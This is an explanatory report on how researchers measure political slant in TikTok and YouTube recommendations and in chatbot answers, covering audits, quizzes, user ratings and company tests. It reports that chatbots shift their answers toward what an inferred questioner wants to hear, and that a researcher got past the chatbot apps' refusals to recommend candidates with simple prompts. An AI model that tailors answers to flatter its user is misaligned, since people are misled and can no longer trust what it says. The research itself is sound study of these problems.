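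A user's reaction to a video becomes training data. YouTube continuously trains its ranking model on the past few days of activity. Users can only react to what they see, so a clip that the model ranks too low gets few reactions that could correct its ranking. YouTube's system therefore occasionally moves a random candidate to the top, and engineers use the reactions to check the model. The random clip still comes from the short list, so this can't correct a slant in the gathering stage.

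### Five sources of slant in a feed

If a user's feed leans Republican, the simplest explanation is that Republican creators upload more videos. Researchers can check this if they can get a fair sample of uploads.

The user may also be seeing conservative clips because they followed conservative creators or watched those creators' clips to the end. Comparing new accounts with identical histories rules out this cause.

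A third possibility is that the score favours a style that one side uses more. Suppose each party uploads 100 clips, and 30 of the Democratic clips and 60 of the Republican clips are attacks. A feed of only attack clips would show two Republican clips for every Democratic one, even though both parties uploaded the same number and no one preferred either party.

Moderation can tilt a feed in a similar way. If a platform bans insults and enforces the rule evenly, the party whose clips contain more insults will lose more clips. Whether people call that biased depends on whether they think fairness means treating similar clips alike or getting similar results for both parties. Moderators and filters also make mistakes, which may affect one party more than the other.

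The last cause is deliberate interference, in which an owner or a government has the platform promote or suppress a subject. People suspect this cause the most, but a lopsided feed alone doesn't prove it. Auditors who find partisan skew still have to work out which of the five causes produced it, and more than one may have contributed.

### What politicians learn from their view counts

The recommender also affects which videos get made, because creators can see how each clip performs and make more of what works. If attacks get more views than explainers, a campaign team that checks its statistics will probably post more attacks. The recommender then has more attacks to choose from, so the feed can become more hostile even if nobody planned it.

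*TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues, 2025) measured the incentive in this loop. The researchers collected 25,292 videos that German politicians, parties and parliamentary groups posted in roughly the nine months before the February 2025 election. They used a language model to label each video's tone and whether it expressed hostility towards another group, and checked the labelling by hand. They then related these traits to engagement, controlling for the party, the account, the month and features such as video length.

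Videos hostile to another group had 37 percent more views, 49 percent more likes and 79 percent more comments than otherwise similar videos. Videos expressing disgust had 50 percent more views and nearly twice as many shares. Videos expressing anger had only about 9 percent more views, and those expressing fear showed no clear difference. Videos that the model rated as highly relatable had 37 percent fewer views than those it rated low, although influencers are usually advised to be relatable.

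The far-right AfD and the far-left Die Linke used hostility most often, in 78 and 61 percent of their videos respectively, compared with an average of 49 percent across all parties. Videos from both parties also had more than twice as many views as those from the centre-left SPD, even after the researchers accounted for tone. Because parties at both ends of German politics had this advantage, an audit that averaged the feed on a left–right scale could miss much of it.

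These are correlations, and view counts depend on both what the algorithm showed and what users chose to watch. Both parties made historic gains at the election, especially among young people, who make up much of TikTok's audience, so some of their extra views may reflect that popularity. Solovev and colleagues provide good evidence that hostile videos got more engagement, but they didn't test whether politicians became more hostile after a clip did well.

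### How far users can steer TikTok

TikTok users can skip a video they dislike or tap "Not Interested". Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both options in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using automated accounts that imitate users, known as sock puppets. They copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts, so that the copies differed only in what they did next. The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting.

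TikTok's feed adapted quickly to an account's interests. After an account searched for cooking and watched 25 of the results, 89 of the next 200 videos in its feed were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 89 and 3.

The researchers first tested how to undo this on copies of a cooking account. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16 percent for copies that skipped it, and under 5 percent, about the level of a new account, for copies that marked it "Not Interested". "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten of fifteen further runs across the three topics, and about equally well in the other five. TikTok puts the option in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, so many users may not know it exists.

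The improvement was often temporary. When accounts started watching a topic again, it returned in 11 of 15 runs where they had skipped it and in 5 of 15 where they had used "Not Interested".

Political feeds are probably harder to steer than the sock puppets' feeds. Someone who rejects a clip attacking their own party may want fewer attacks, less of that creator or no politics at all, and a single tap doesn't show which. People also linger on clips that infuriate them, and the system may count that time as interest. The sock puppets were more consistent than any real user, since each one favored a single topic and kept the same preference throughout a phase.

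### From politics to entertainment on YouTube Shorts

A recommender can also lead people away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) started from about 2,100 Shorts on the South China Sea dispute, 281 on Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and about 2,100 on general subjects. An automated browser scrolled through 50 recommendations from each starting video, watching every video for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute. The language model GPT-4o then classified the videos by topic, emotion and relevance to the starting subject.

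Relevance to the topic fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, and watching for longer didn't keep the recommendations on topic. Most of what followed was entertainment, with more joyful videos and fewer angry ones. Even among the general videos, the political share fell from about a tenth to almost nothing.

The browser was logged out and had no history, so these results describe what YouTube shows a new viewer. Someone who has watched political Shorts every day for a year may well see more of them. The labels also contain errors. GPT-4o assigned the right topic to about 85 percent of items in two collections of news texts, but nobody had a comparable set of labelled Shorts to test it on.

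The drift towards cheerful entertainment and the German finding that hostile videos do well come from different platforms, but both could hold on the same one. Most people probably prefer comedy to politics, so a recommender that predicts engagement will often leave politics out. Among the political clips that remain, the most divisive may still score best. A typical user would then see few political clips, and those would be unusually hostile.

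### TikTok's new owners

In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to divest the American app or face a ban, partly out of fear that the Chinese government could use the algorithm to influence what Americans watch. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the US business into a joint venture called TikTok USDS. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX together hold 45 percent of it, and ByteDance holds 19.9 percent, according to a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). Gordon (2026) points out in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years ago.

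ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which is to retrain it on American users' data. The law rules out any cooperation between the two companies on operating a recommendation algorithm, and Senator Edward Markey argues that the licence is such cooperation (Markey 2026, *Letter to TikTok USDS*). President Trump, however, determined that the deal complied with the law. The Office of Legal Counsel then concluded that the new TikTok no longer fell under a separate ban on government devices, and in August the White House budget director lifted that ban in a one-paragraph memo (Vought 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). The office's opinion takes its description of the retraining from a letter by the joint venture's lawyer, so it adds no independent evidence about the algorithm.

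It also matters which parts of the system the company retrains. Retraining would update the predicted reactions in the scoring formula above, but it might not change the weights or a rule that demotes a subject. Tech Policy Press' *Mandated TikTok Transparency Is Needed to Protect US Users* raises the possibility that Chinese influence is too deeply embedded in the algorithm for new data to remove it. American data could also preserve an old slant, because it records reactions to clips that the earlier algorithm showed people. In May, Markey asked the company whether it would retrain the whole system or only parts of it, and on what kinds of data.

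The other safeguard is inspecting the code. Markey cites an estimate of two billion lines, which Oracle expected would take three years to review. Reviewers would also have to recognise a political adjustment among thousands of commercial ones. If ByteDance sent an urgent security fix, the joint venture might have to choose between installing it quickly and inspecting it properly.

Accounts of who controls the algorithm differ. Before the deal closed, a White House official said the joint venture would run its own copy under constant monitoring by Oracle, CBS News reported. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, objects that ByteDance keeps control of the source code and may still be able to manipulate content. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, Oracle can audit what the algorithm does but can't independently change how it works or block updates that come from ByteDance's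 intellectual property. The licence terms would help settle this, and Markey has asked for a copy.

Many American users had the opposite worry, that the new owners would favour Trump, since Oracle's Larry Ellison is a close ally of his. Around the time of the handover, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and Alex Pretti, who had been fatally shot in Minneapolis. Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven co-authors examined view counts for more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Views of political videos had dropped almost to zero after a data-centre outage, but so had views of videos about recipes and the Oscars, and all of them then began to recover. This is strong evidence that a broad political purge didn't cause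 the drop.

The researchers could not rule out that TikTok had removed or hidden a small number of posts. They also had no access to private messages, where some users said the app blocked the word "Epstein". TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm since the new investors arrived, and Guinaudeau replied that outsiders could not verify such statements. Outsiders would notice if political videos vanished altogether, but a subtle change is nearly impossible to detect without more data from the company. In the two-clip example, a hidden penalty of 25 percent would cut the attack clip's score from 17 to 12.75 and put the explainer first. To outsiders, that would look much like users losing interest in attacks.

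## Measuring political slant in chatbot answers

Researchers measure a chatbot's slant by giving it political questions and scoring the answers. They have used quizzes, panels of ordinary users, automated graders, journalists and recordings from real accounts. The choice of method greatly affects the results, so OpenAI's models look strongly left-leaning in some tests and close to balanced in others.

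### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The simplest method is to give the model a political quiz written for people. The best-known quiz is the Political Compass, a website where people mark whether they agree with each of 62 statements. It then places them on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models this quiz and two similar ones, SapplyValues and 8 Values. Each model took each quiz ten times, starting afresh each time, and the researchers entered the answers on the official websites so that the quiz makers' own formulas scored them. About 96 percent of the models scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, and none scored on the right. The scores were stable. On most scales, differences between models explained over 90 percent of the variation, and differences between runs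 of the same model explained the rest. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a test of 16 leading models in which 15 stayed on the left through dozens of repetitions. Reordering or rewording the questions barely changed the results.

A quiz can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. If two quizzes measure the same trait, a model that scores high on one should score high on the other. The economic scales of the Political Compass and SapplyValues correlated moderately (0.55), but the Political Compass's social scale had almost no correlation (0.05) with SapplyValues' scale for state authority. It correlated more strongly with the scale for cultural progressivism (−0.64). If the Political Compass labels a model "libertarian", the model's answers may therefore just be culturally progressive and not particularly opposed to a powerful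 state.

Quiz scores may also be a poor guide to how models handle practical tasks. In the same audit, the models read the headlines and opening paragraphs of about 1,000 news articles and rated each from far left to far right. They often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, though a left-leaning reader might be expected to label them as right-leaning. They correctly identified 19 percent of the far-left articles but only 2 percent of the far-right ones.

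The political centre also differs by country. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several leading models questions from Danish voting-advice tests, according to the University of Copenhagen press release *Researchers*. All the models scored at or to the left of the centre, near parties such as the Social Democrats. When the researchers then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, the chatbots recommended three parties too often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party first. Evidently, one can't tell from a chatbot's left-of-centre quiz score which parties it will recommend.

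A Swedish team had six models write analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts on 107 political issues instead of answering a quiz, then compared the 148,000 texts with the positions of the parties in Sweden's parliament. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. These results don't necessarily conflict with the American ones, because an answer in favour of publicly funded health care is left-wing in the United States but unremarkable in Sweden.

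### How the questioner changes the answers

Anyone who measures slant with a quiz also assumes that a model gives everyone roughly the same answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the Political Compass, a shorter quiz from Pew Research Center and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

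For the survey questions, the researchers calculated whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of shifting along the answer scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other.

| Share choosing each answer | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
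| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model, over many runs | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The calculation uses running totals. After the first, second and third answers, the totals are 40, 70 and 90 for Democrats, 10, 30 and 60 for Republicans, and 20, 70 and 90 for the model. The model's gaps from the Democrats add up to 20, and its gaps from the Republicans add up to 80. Dividing by three, the number of steps on the scale, gives distances of about 7 and 27 points, so this model is closer to the Democrats.

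All six models leaned left on all three tests when they had no information about who was asking. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, 70 to 77 percent of their answers were closer to those of Democrats. Törnberg and Schimmel then put one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved to the right of centre, while GPT-4o remained on the left. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to between 85 and 93 percent. Measured by distance, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

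Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy towards the auditor. They argue that a model given a bare multiple-choice question infers that a researcher is asking and expects a liberal answer. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time if the questioner had no introduction, 87 percent if the questioner was introduced as progressive, and 19 percent if introduced as conservative.

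The experiment shows that a single quiz score can't describe how a model answers everybody. It is weaker evidence that models usually lean left because of a guess about who is testing them. The results barely changed when the questioner claimed to be a university researcher, which would happen if models already assume a researcher is asking, but also if that assumption doesn't affect their answers. A model's report of what someone wants to hear is unreliable, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, and a left-leaning model might simply name its own usual answer. Models that are already closer to Democrats on three-quarters of the questions also have more room to move right than left. A model could also read the sentence about the conservative Republican as a request to answer like one.

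Törnberg and Schimmel recommend testing each model with a range of realistic questioners and reporting all the results.

### Ratings by ordinary users

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to questions on 30 political topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. The participants compared answers in pairs without being told which models wrote them, and made 180,126 judgements, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

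Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats did for seven of them. The Democrats' ratings make the finding much more convincing, because they had no partisan reason to report a left slant.

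Participants perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, which they rated the most neutral. The average ratings for models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived left slant, despite the company's promise of neutrality.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because execution allows no second chance. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and participants rated the answer as left-leaning. The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. With this instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

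Participants saw the neutral answers as less slanted and better, and the Polarization Research Lab found the largest improvement in perceived slant among Republicans. A company could add such an instruction to its system prompt. Users can also type it themselves, though those who don't suspect a slant are unlikely to do so.

The obvious weakness of this method is that people can be wrong about what is neutral. Hall cautions that an answer may be factually correct without seeming neutral, or the reverse. A chatbot might even seem biased, Hall told Harrison, merely because it adopts the tone of someone who only reports facts. This is less of a problem for questions like the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree, than it would be for vaccines or election fraud. Participants may also miss a slant when an answer omits an argument they don't know. Harrison also points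 out that neutral answers can favour the status quo, which is itself a political position.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies can run much larger tests because they use models as graders. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", the conservative one includes "our country is being invaded", and the neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. A GPT-5 model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's definition.

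On neutral or mildly slanted questions, OpenAI found little or no bias. Over the whole test, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models did better. When there was bias, the model usually presented an opinion as its own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's emotional language. The score doesn't show whether the remaining bias favours the left or the right. These results are from October 2025, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.

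OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because the total includes responses about recipes, code and homework. If only one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that a tenth of the political responses showed bias.

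Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test based on pairs of opposite requests. One request might ask for a persuasive essay supporting a Democratic health policy, and the other for one supporting the Republican alternative. A Claude model checks whether the tested chatbot's two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. If the chatbot writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair fails. The grader also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the chatbot refuses to answer. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics.

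In a November 2025 test by Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so GPT-5's score may be lower than ChatGPT's would have been.

Claude's scores have remained high. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, both models from 2026. In September, Mythos 5.1 reached 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The improvement came from more equal treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for arguments meant to persuade the user. With scores this close to 100, the test can no longer distinguish well between the best models.

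A chatbot can also score high and still be slanted. It could write equally good essays for both parties on request but favour one of them when a user asks an open question. This test would mostly miss that, because the requests in a pair usually state which side the user wants.

Both companies use their own models as graders, so the grading may not be fair. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 percent of individual even-handedness ratings, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. But two models trained on similar text could agree because they make the same mistakes. The two graders also disagreed notably on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

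### Press tests that force an answer

The Washington Post put the questions from Westwood's study to six models in 2026 and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post asked each question five times to check that the models were consistent. An AI model that sorted the repeated answers agreed with the reporter in 98 percent of cases.

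GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides the rest of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though fewer than it gave left-leaning ones. Arya, a model the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers and only right-leaning arguments far less often.

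Google and OpenAI told the Post that they couldn't reproduce its results, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. A model that has to answer a question about taxes or abortion in thirty words may have room for only one argument. Without the Post's word limit and other instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 present both sides of the same questions far more often.

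The test shows which side a model presents when it has room for only one. That matters for short answers, such as those from a voice assistant, but the test exaggerates the slant in the longer replies that chatbots usually write.

Some of the questions also treated positions as right-leaning that many conservatives would reject. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and the scoring counted this as balance, but a model that argues only against conquest isn't necessarily left-wing.

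In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. It told them to name one candidate and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Both models could search the web. When they named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time.

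Those percentages leave out refusals. Each model gave 1,437 answers, three per race, including 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok, according to 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Including refusals, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 percent of its answers and Grok recommended a Republican in 66 percent. The local electorate seems to have had little influence. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

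A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model that rates every Democrat very slightly higher will choose the Democrat every time, just as an enthusiastic partisan would.

Web search may have contributed to Grok's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. Convovo also ran a version with search off and the candidates' names and parties in the question. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because this version changed both search and the question, it can't show the effect of search alone.

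### Why the app can answer differently

Convovo and the Post used an application programming interface (API), which lets developers send text to a model from their own software. Most academic audits also use APIs because they're cheap and easy to automate. An app like ChatGPT adds a system prompt, search tools and often memory. Even when memory is off, the model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and data about how they use the product, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project.

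These additions can change an answer completely. When Convovo's researchers asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps their question, both refused to recommend a candidate. OpenAI argued that the API results therefore don't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). But Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. This suggests that the apps' safeguards hide the models' slant without removing it.

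An API test can therefore overstate the slant that ChatGPT users see. It can also miss slant that comes from the app, such as through a system prompt like Grok's or saved information about the user. API results are still relevant to the public because other companies build products on the same models and may not add the same safeguards.

### Inside 160 ChatGPT accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University avoided this problem in its midterm study by testing ChatGPT in people's own accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news.

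The repetition lets the researchers allow for the randomness in ChatGPT's answers. Suppose the judges score one person's two answers with memory at −1 and −1, and the two without memory at 0 and −0.5, where negative numbers favour Democrats. Across the four possible pairings, an answer with memory differs from one without by an average of 0.75 points. The two answers with memory differ by 0 and the two without by 0.5, an average of 0.25. Subtracting this ordinary variation from 0.75 leaves an effect of 0.5 points. The judges, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, didn't know which answers had used memory.

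On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, a small shift of less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The effect on slant was largest for questions about the news. The researchers found no substantial change in tone or in the sources the answers cited.

A few answers changed far more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3, the most Democratic score possible, and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two answers in the study made an outright recommendation, both with memory on.

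This average effect is much smaller than the swings Törnberg and Schimmel produced by stating the questioner's party. The two studies use different scales, but their methods also give good reason to expect a gap. In the Princeton study, ChatGPT had to infer a person's politics from old conversations, which may not have been about politics. It also had a system prompt and wrote full answers, while the models in the other study chose from fixed options. Few people begin a question by stating their party and ideology, so the Princeton result is probably the better guide to everyday use.

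The study is limited to one chatbot, five states and 160 people who were willing to install the extension. Political scientists wrote the questions, so the participants weren't asking what they would have asked unprompted. The main comparison, between memory on and memory off, shows how much ChatGPT adapts to its users but not whether it leans left or right overall.

### Direction, size and baselines

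Most chatbots lean left by American standards, according to quizzes, user ratings and the Post's test. These methods have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain the agreement. Politics in Washington doesn't seem to have changed that lean much. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings, an American think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly in response to those politics.

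The size of the lean is much less certain because it depends on how freely the model can answer. Forced-choice questions make the lean look very large, while longer answers often present both sides. No study has yet measured the overall lean of ordinary conversations in a way that outsiders can check.

The methods agree fairly well on which companies' models are the most and least slanted, as the table shows. The tests cover different generations of models.

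| Company | Perceived slant, Westwood and colleagues (2025) | Even-handedness, Anthropic (November 2025) | Only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Close to neutral | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | – | 94–95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | – | 70% |
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 89% | 80% |

Google's models did best in all three tests, and OpenAI's did worst among the five companies in each test that included them. In the Swedish study, however, GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral and balanced texts. DeepSeek's position changed between 2025 and 2026, which could be due to a newer model or the 30-word limit. Grok is the hardest to classify. American participants rated xAI's models as left-leaning in 2025, and Grok 4.3 still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers to the Post, but Grok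 4.7 mostly recommended Republicans a few months later. The change could come from the newer version, from web search or from the difference between arguing about policies and choosing candidates.

The methods also define neutrality differently. The Political Compass uses the midpoint its makers chose. Törnberg and Schimmel's comparison uses the point halfway between the average Democrat and the average Republican, and Westwood's study uses whatever its participants considered neutral. Anthropic and the Post both define it as equal treatment, but Anthropic compares the replies to two opposite requests, while the Post looks for both sides within one answer. OpenAI uses its own rulebook, the Swedish researchers compare models with the parties in parliament, and the Princeton study compares ChatGPT with itself.

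## Measuring political slant in video recommendations

Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and compare the answers, but a video feed has no question to repeat. Each user sees a different sequence of clips, and an auditor has to separate the algorithm's effect on that sequence from the effect of the user's own behavior.

Only the platform knows which videos it could have shown a user and how it scored them. Outsiders have therefore built automated accounts with controlled habits, copied the viewing histories of real people, or tracked the public view counts of political videos. Each method implies a different standard for a fair feed.

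### 323 TikTok accounts during the 2024 campaign

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tested whether TikTok treated Democrats and Republicans alike before the 2024 presidential election. Every week from late April to early November, the team at New York University Abu Dhabi opened 21 new sock puppet accounts, each on its own phone and posing as a user aged 22 to 24. False GPS coordinates and private servers made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia.

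To train an account, the researchers first had it watch up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, for a minute each. Three accounts a week, all in Georgia, skipped this training. The researchers had paired the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, so that neither group of accounts would be trained on more popular channels. After a day's pause, every account scrolled through TikTok's main feed, the For You page, for the rest of the week, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each, whatever they were about. Then the researchers reset the phones and started again.

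TikTok suspended some accounts and others lost their internet connection, so only 323 of 567 runs lasted long enough to include in the analysis. The accounts in those runs received 284,093 recommended videos. About a quarter of these had an English transcript, and three language models voted on whether each transcript was political and which party it supported or attacked. A video that praised Republicans or attacked Democrats counted as Republican-aligned, and one that did the reverse counted as Democratic-aligned.

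An account's score was the Republican-aligned share of its political videos minus the Democratic-aligned share. The numbers in this example are invented, but the gaps between the two accounts are close to the real ones.

| Per 100 political videos | Republican-trained account | Democratic-trained account |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the account's own party | 60 | 48 |
| Aligned with the other party | 8 | 16 |
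| Neutral | 32 | 36 |
| Score | +0.52 | −0.32 |

If TikTok had treated the two accounts alike, their scores would add up to zero. Here they add up to +0.20, because the Republican account got 12 more clips from its own side than the Democratic account did, and 8 fewer from the other side.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5 percent more clips from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did, while Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5 percent more from the other side than Republican-trained accounts did. They report these gaps as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points, judging by the underlying shares. Republican-trained accounts got significantly more own-side content in all three states.

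### Mostly attacks on Democrats

TikTok rarely showed Democratic or Republican accounts clips praising the other party. Democratic accounts saw pro-Republican clips 2.9 percent of the time, and Republican accounts saw pro-Democratic clips 2.3 percent of the time. But Democratic accounts saw clips attacking Democrats 14.2 percent of the time, while Republican accounts saw clips attacking Republicans only 5.8 percent of the time.

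The mix also depended on the subject. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 59 percent of the partisan foreign-policy clips shown to Democratic accounts were Republican-aligned. Those accounts were also shown many Republican-aligned clips about immigration and crime. Abortion was the main subject on which Republican accounts were shown clips from the other side, but only a quarter of the abortion clips they saw were Democratic-aligned. Democratic accounts received 27 percent of TikTok's recommendations of videos from Donald Trump's channel, and Republican accounts received 15 percent of its recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos.

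### 48 models of popularity

A recommender that rewards engagement could favour Republicans because their videos are more popular. To test this, the team simulated feeds that chose videos by popularity. In one simulation, a video with 10,000 likes was ten times as likely to appear as one with 1,000. Others used comments, shares, plays, the channel's followers or a combination of measures. The team built 16 such models in three versions each, for a total of 48. Two of the three versions also favoured newer videos.

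None came close to the observed skew of about 0.2, and most predicted a feed that leaned Democratic. The researchers also checked whether Democrats were drawing Republican videos into their feeds by commenting on them. In a sample of comments, they found no significant difference in how often each side commented on the other's videos.

These tests make raw popularity an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out a ranking score like TikTok's, which also uses watch time, because TikTok doesn't publish that data. If viewers watch attacks on Democrats for longer, those videos could score higher without getting more likes. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that, to explain the results, this hidden advantage would have to be 9.4 times as large as Republican videos' advantage on a combination of visible measures. How implausible that is depends on how closely watch time follows likes and comments,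 which only TikTok can check.

As in Germany, hostile videos did well on TikTok during the US campaign. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, examined 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently attracted more engagement. This pattern could produce the Republican skew only if attacks on Democrats were more numerous or more engaging than attacks on Republicans.

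The training videos are a more serious weakness. Eight of the twelve Democratic training channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones belonged mostly to independent creators. TikTok may have recommended different videos to the two groups of accounts because of this difference. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks, which could have contributed to the difference in recommendations, although the gap wasn't statistically significant and the share of attacks an account had watched in training didn't predict how many it later received.

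### From a skewed feed to a rigged election

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* can't show what anyone intended. The researchers say their findings "don't tell us that TikTok deliberately put its thumb on the scale".

The study also cannot show any effect on votes, because its accounts were automated. IBTimes UK's *'The Election Was Rigged'* (2026) nevertheless presented it as confirmation that algorithms "pushed Trump to victory". To support that claim, researchers would have to know how much real voters' feeds were skewed, whether the clips changed voters' minds, and whether enough of the voters who changed their minds lived in the states that decided the election.

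The team surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had moved towards their own side over the previous year. This fits the audit, but 55 percent of the sample was Republican, and people answered after Trump had won, which may have affected how they remembered their feeds.

The accounts were also only a week old, and they expressed no preferences after their training. A real Democrat who kept swiping past attacks on Democrats might soon see fewer of them. The study ended in November 2024, when TikTok got better at detecting bots, so it predates the new owners and their planned retraining of the algorithm. The result is good evidence of a Republican skew in the feeds of new accounts in 2024, but it may not describe the feeds people see today.

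### Left-leaning and right-leaning audits of YouTube

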